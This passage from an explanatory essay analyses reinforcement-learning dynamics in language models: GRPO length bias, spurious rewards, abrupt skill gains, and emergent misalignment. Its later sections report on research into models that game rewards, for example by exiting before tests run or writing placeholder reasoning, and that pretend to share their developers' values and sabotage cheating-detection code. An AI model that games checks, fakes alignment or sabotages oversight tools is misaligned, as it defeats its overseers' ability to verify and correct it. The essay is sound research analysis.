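A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

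A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also divides by the length of the answer, so each token gets a weight of A/length. (The full formula also limits the size of each change.) For advantages of 1 and −1, the weights are as follows:

| Answer | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, advantage 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
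| Wrong, advantage −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Because training divides each answer's contribution by its length, it discourages each token of a wrong answer only a tenth as strongly when the answer is ten times as long. The model therefore drifts towards long answers among the wrong ones, although the same division favours short answers when they are right.

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and another with Dr. GRPO. Answers at first grew longer as rewards rose under both methods. They kept growing under ordinary GRPO after the rewards had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. It also made wrong answers on test questions substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

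Longer answers late in training can thus come from the algorithm without any improvement in reasoning. But Liu's comparison removed two divisions at once, and the division by the standard deviation could also affect length. It gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong, and hard questions probably produce longer answers. If one answer in 16 is correct, that answer's advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 when half are correct. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5. Two more runs, each removing only one of the divisions, would separate their effects.

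The bias also doesn't explain the early growth, because answers lengthened as rewards rose even under Dr. GRPO. Answers may have lengthened because longer reasoning earned more reward. If R1-Zero's correct answers grew longer, the division by length can't be the cause, since it favors shorter correct answers.

Using a different algorithm doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The formula for PPO, an older method than GRPO, doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Several teams had reported that answers lengthened under PPO too, but at least two of them used code with the same bias, which weakens their results as independent confirmation of DeepSeek's.

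### Gains that need little from the reward

A model's score can also rise quickly early in reinforcement learning because the model is recovering from a bad prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with different templates, the standard text that surrounds each question. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average score on five mathematics tests depended heavily on the template. After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, it reached about 40 per cent with every template.

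| Template | Score before | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | 7 points |

A team that used DeepSeek's template could report that reinforcement learning had made the model five times as accurate, but without a template the model was already fairly good and would improve only modestly. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so that an unfamiliar template disrupts an ability the model already has. They therefore advise caution about large gains from pure reinforcement learning.

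In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and made the reward meaningless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured how much its accuracy changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reward given for | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (the reward was random) | 21.4 points |

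Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to something Qwen already did in 65 per cent of its answers, which was to work through the problem by writing code, although it couldn't run the code. These answers tended to be more accurate, and their share rose above 90 per cent after training, even when the rewards were spurious.

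Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though on average they push each answer up as often as down. To explain this, Shao and colleagues point to a limit in GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the limit at 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1, so the limit never restrains its rise. Random rewards therefore tend to favour what the model already does. When the researchers removed the effect of the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

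The same rewards often did not improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. If a model's existing habits don't include a more accurate way of solving problems, strengthening them won't raise its score. The gain from random rewards therefore depends on both the limit in the algorithm and the habit learned in pretraining.

Correct rewards still gave Qwen 7.7 points more than random ones, and they matter much more for models without that habit. Qwen is also unusually easy to improve. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 with its own template and 69.0 per cent without a template, a gain of 18 points with no training. To credit a jump to a new reward, researchers therefore need a comparison run with a random reward, preferably on more than one family of models.

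### The contribution of earlier stages

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, changing the earlier training should change how much it can achieve. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from Meta that is weak at mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved the original model only slightly. They then applied the same algorithm to two versions that had received further pretraining, one on mathematical text and the other on that text followed by questions joined to their answers. Both improved much more.

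This is good evidence that pretraining data can determine whether a later stage produces a large gain. The jump then appears during reinforcement learning, but an important engineered cause is in a dataset from months earlier, which a log of only the reinforcement-learning stage would not include.

Ordinary pretraining text is too varied for anyone to know exactly what kinds of problem a model has already been trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead used artificial reasoning tasks built from simple operations, so the amount of each kind could be controlled at each stage of training. The test was whether a model could solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this success rate only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could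 already do. If the problems were too easy, the model only became more consistent, and if they were too hard, it rarely produced anything it could learn from.

Reinforcement learning could also extend a skill to a new setting, such as the same arithmetic in a story about other objects, but only if the model had a small amount of pretraining on that setting. For a fixed amount of computation, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone. These results come from small models and artificial problems, but they help explain why other studies seem to contradict each other. Studies tend to find that reinforcement learning adds new abilities when they use problems at the edge of a model's competence, but not when the problems are easy or very hard.

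Researchers can also measure how much each part of a model's behaviour contributed to a gain, without any further training. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) does this for search agents, models that look up information before they answer. Reinforcement learning had raised these agents' accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. To produce each answer, the method divides four jobs between the trained model and the same model before reinforcement learning: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. It tests all 16 ways of assigning the jobs.

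Better queries never accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gain, which is surprising for a search agent. In larger models, and in those that already answered in the right format, extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. In smaller base models, much of the gain required the trained model to do both the reasoning and the deciding. Selvendran divides credit for the gain by Shapley averaging and reports the interactions separately. The method shows which parts of an agent's work improved, but not whether the reward, the algorithm or the training questions caused the improvement.

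### Skills that appear abruptly

Sun and colleagues (2025) found much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can suddenly produce a new skill. They built a set of artificial programming tasks called DELTA and chose families of problems that a model never solved in many attempts. During training, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly as the model reached almost perfect accuracy.

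Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but unlike the networks that learned modular arithmetic, the model fails even on its training problems until the jump.

A long wait followed by a quick rise is what one would expect from an algorithm such as GRPO. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. The chance that a group contains at least one success depends on p, the model's chance of success on a single attempt:

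| p | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

While the success rate p is small, a tenfold increase in p gives the model nearly ten times as many groups that contain a success. Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up until most groups contain one. The resulting jump can happen without any change in the training schedule at that point.

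A model whose p is practically zero may never start to improve. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a reward that gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. They also tried other aids, such as showing the model its earlier successes again and moving from easy problems to hard ones. The partial credit is an engineered cause of the skill appearing at all, but the timing of the jump is emergent, because the developers chose when to change the reward and not when the model would discover the skill.

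The reward that jumped is an all-or-nothing score, so the skill may have improved more gradually than the reward did. Researchers can check this by plotting the partial-credit score over the whole run, including after it stops counting towards the reward.

It is also hard to prove that a skill is new. If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about 31 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which is enough to learn from. Failures on many similar problems lower the bound considerably if the problems are about equally hard. Even then, the model may have known every component of the solution and lacked only the ability to combine them. Sun and colleagues found that the trained models did well on recombined skills but remained weak on problems that needed a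 fundamentally different approach.

DELTA and the studies of Qwen are compatible. Random rewards can strengthen a common habit, but they are very unlikely to teach a model to write programs that it almost never gets right. A developer who sees a jump can check whether the model learned a new skill by testing the starting checkpoint many times on the same problems, with more than one template. If the checkpoint already solves a substantial share of them, the jump probably comes from using an existing skill more often.

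### When cheating spreads to other conduct

A model can also learn to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Xie's model learned several ways to satisfy an early version of the reward without solving the puzzle properly, such as guessing repeatedly or writing "thinking process here" in place of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case in which another model did the scoring, and the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek limited the damage by using model-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

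These models only learned to cheat at their assigned tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that learning to cheat could also lead to much worse behaviour. They gave a pretrained Anthropic model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training where such cheating was possible. One method was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests could run.

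The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores on a range of tests for harmful conduct also rose sharply, although the training tasks were not meant to teach such conduct. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' values. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

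The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the other harmful conduct, but another change in the model at that moment could have caused both. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers kept the tasks and the reward the same but added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other harmful conduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

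Cheating alone is therefore not enough to produce the wider misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that the model's existing associations explain the difference. In human writing, people who cheat against instructions tend to be dishonest in other ways, while people who break a rule with permission do not. Training that strengthens cheating without permission may also strengthen the other dishonest traits associated with it.

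Alternatively, the model might have learned to behave badly only when the extra line was present, so that it behaved well in later tests only because the line was missing. Testing the model with the line restored would help to distinguish this explanation from the researchers' own, which gives no reason to expect sabotage to return when someone permits cheating on a programming exercise.

It is also unclear whether the run contained one sudden change or two. If wider misconduct such as sabotage rises in proportion to cheating, an abrupt rise in cheating is enough to explain an abrupt rise in the wider misconduct, and only the rise in cheating needs a separate explanation. Plotting the wider misconduct against the rate of cheating, rather than against the training step, would show whether this is the case. A straight line would mean one change, while a sharp bend would suggest that the wider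 misconduct has its own threshold.

### Abrupt changes in emergent misalignment

The term "emergent misalignment" comes from an earlier study by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It did not do so when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. As in MacDiarmid's experiment, the same trained behaviour generalised differently depending on its context.

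"Emergent" here means unintended. The cause can still be identified, as an engineered cause can, because removing the flawed examples or changing the requests that came with them removes the effect. It remains unexplained why such a narrow set of examples has such a broad effect, and why the effect can appear quickly.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the second question easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They produced the same effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using examples of bad advice on subjects such as medicine. They also trained only a very small added component, called an adapter. In the simplest case, the adapter adds a multiple of a single direction to the model's internal state. This let them track the direction as it formed. It turned sharply within a short part of training, and the model's behavior changed at a corresponding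 point.

The change in behavior was easiest to see when the researchers amplified the adapter's effect. Amplification can make a change look more abrupt than it would be in normal use, because it turns a small movement past some threshold into a large one. The turn in the adapter's direction doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of a sudden internal change. However, the experiment used a very restricted form of training. A model that can adjust all its weights might reach the same behavior more gradually, although the broad misalignment also appeared in ordinary fine-tuning.

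Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, analyzed the model's answers instead of its weights. They compared the distribution of answers before and after each point in fine-tuning and looked for the point where the two differed most. They then used another language model to score the answers on properties described in plain English, such as alignment or wordiness, and calculated how much of the total change each property captured.

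The calculation guards against a common mistake by showing how much of the transition a label leaves out. A researcher who measures only misalignment will describe any transition as a change in misalignment, even if the answers changed in several other ways at the same time. Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed after the peak in gradient size, which other researchers had used to date the transition. Someone who searched the training log at the time of that peak could therefore find the cause of the internal change but miss the cause of the change in behaviour.

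Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that reinforcement learning produces the same transitions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose the examples in advance and the model sees bad advice from the first step, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples. Cheating can therefore affect training only after the model first tries it. As the model then cheats more often, cheating makes up more of the training data. This could make a transition more abrupt and its timing more dependent on chance.

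### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing such changes. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, co-wrote the paper. The framework quantifies the training pressures that change how often a model shows a trait, such as a tendency to cheat. The team tested it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. They aim to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

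Evolutionary biology has a simple formula for the most obvious of these pressures, which is that answers with the trait earn more reward. It is a textbook formula rather than Apollo's own, but it shows what a measurement of this kind can explain. Let p be the share of answers with the trait, and suppose that training raises or lowers the probability of each answer separately, according to its reward. Then

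change in p per step ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where η is the strength of each update. The difference in reward is the pressure on the trait. The factor p(1 − p) makes a rare trait spread slowly at first, because few answers have it, and a nearly universal one slow down at the end, because few answers lack it.

Suppose η times the difference in reward stays at 0.01. The formula then gives these times:

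| Share of answers with the trait at the start | Steps to reach 10% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 240 | 440 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 440 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,160 | 440 |

This is the same curve as in the network with two weights, so an abrupt rise in cheating doesn't require an abrupt change in the reward, the model's goals or anything else.

The formula treats p as a smooth quantity, which fails for very rare traits. If a model writes 512 answers per step, as R1-Zero did, a trait with a rate of one in a million appears about once every 2,000 steps. Training can't reinforce the trait until it appears. Models in two runs with the same pressure could therefore start cheating thousands of steps apart by chance. Giving the model information about how to cheat, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, raises the starting rate, so cheating begins earlier and at a more predictable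 time.

A difference in reward also doesn't show that the trait caused it. In Logic-RL, answers with "verify" scored higher, but the word might have been common in answers that were good for some other reason. Similarly, a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. To find out whether the trait matters, a developer has to change the reward or the trait while holding the rest of the answer fixed.

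The simple formula's weakest assumption is that training adjusts each answer separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so rewarding one kind of answer can change another. MacDiarmid's model became more likely to sabotage research code, although its training tasks rewarded cheating on tests, not sabotage. If sabotage never occurred during training, the formula would put the pressure on it at zero and wrongly predict no change. A useful decomposition has to separate traits that spread because the reward favours them from traits that spread because they share weights with something the reward favours.

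The experiment with permission to cheat would be a demanding test for any such framework. Cheating earned the same reward with and without the extra line, so the direct pressure to cheat should be nearly the same in both runs, and the difference in sabotage has to come from how the update for cheating affects other behavior. If Apollo's measurements, made early in each run, predicted which model would later commit sabotage, developers could use them to stop a run before the sabotage began. If the measurements could explain the difference only afterwards, they would still help to find a cause, but developers would need another experiment to confirm it.

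These measurements also require someone to name the trait first. A developer who tracks cheating and answer length won't learn about a tendency to deceive users unless it affects one of those two. Measuring the strength of a pressure also doesn't identify its source. If longer answers earn more reward, a developer can measure how strongly training favours them, but has to change the length limit or the scoring rule to find out which one is responsible.
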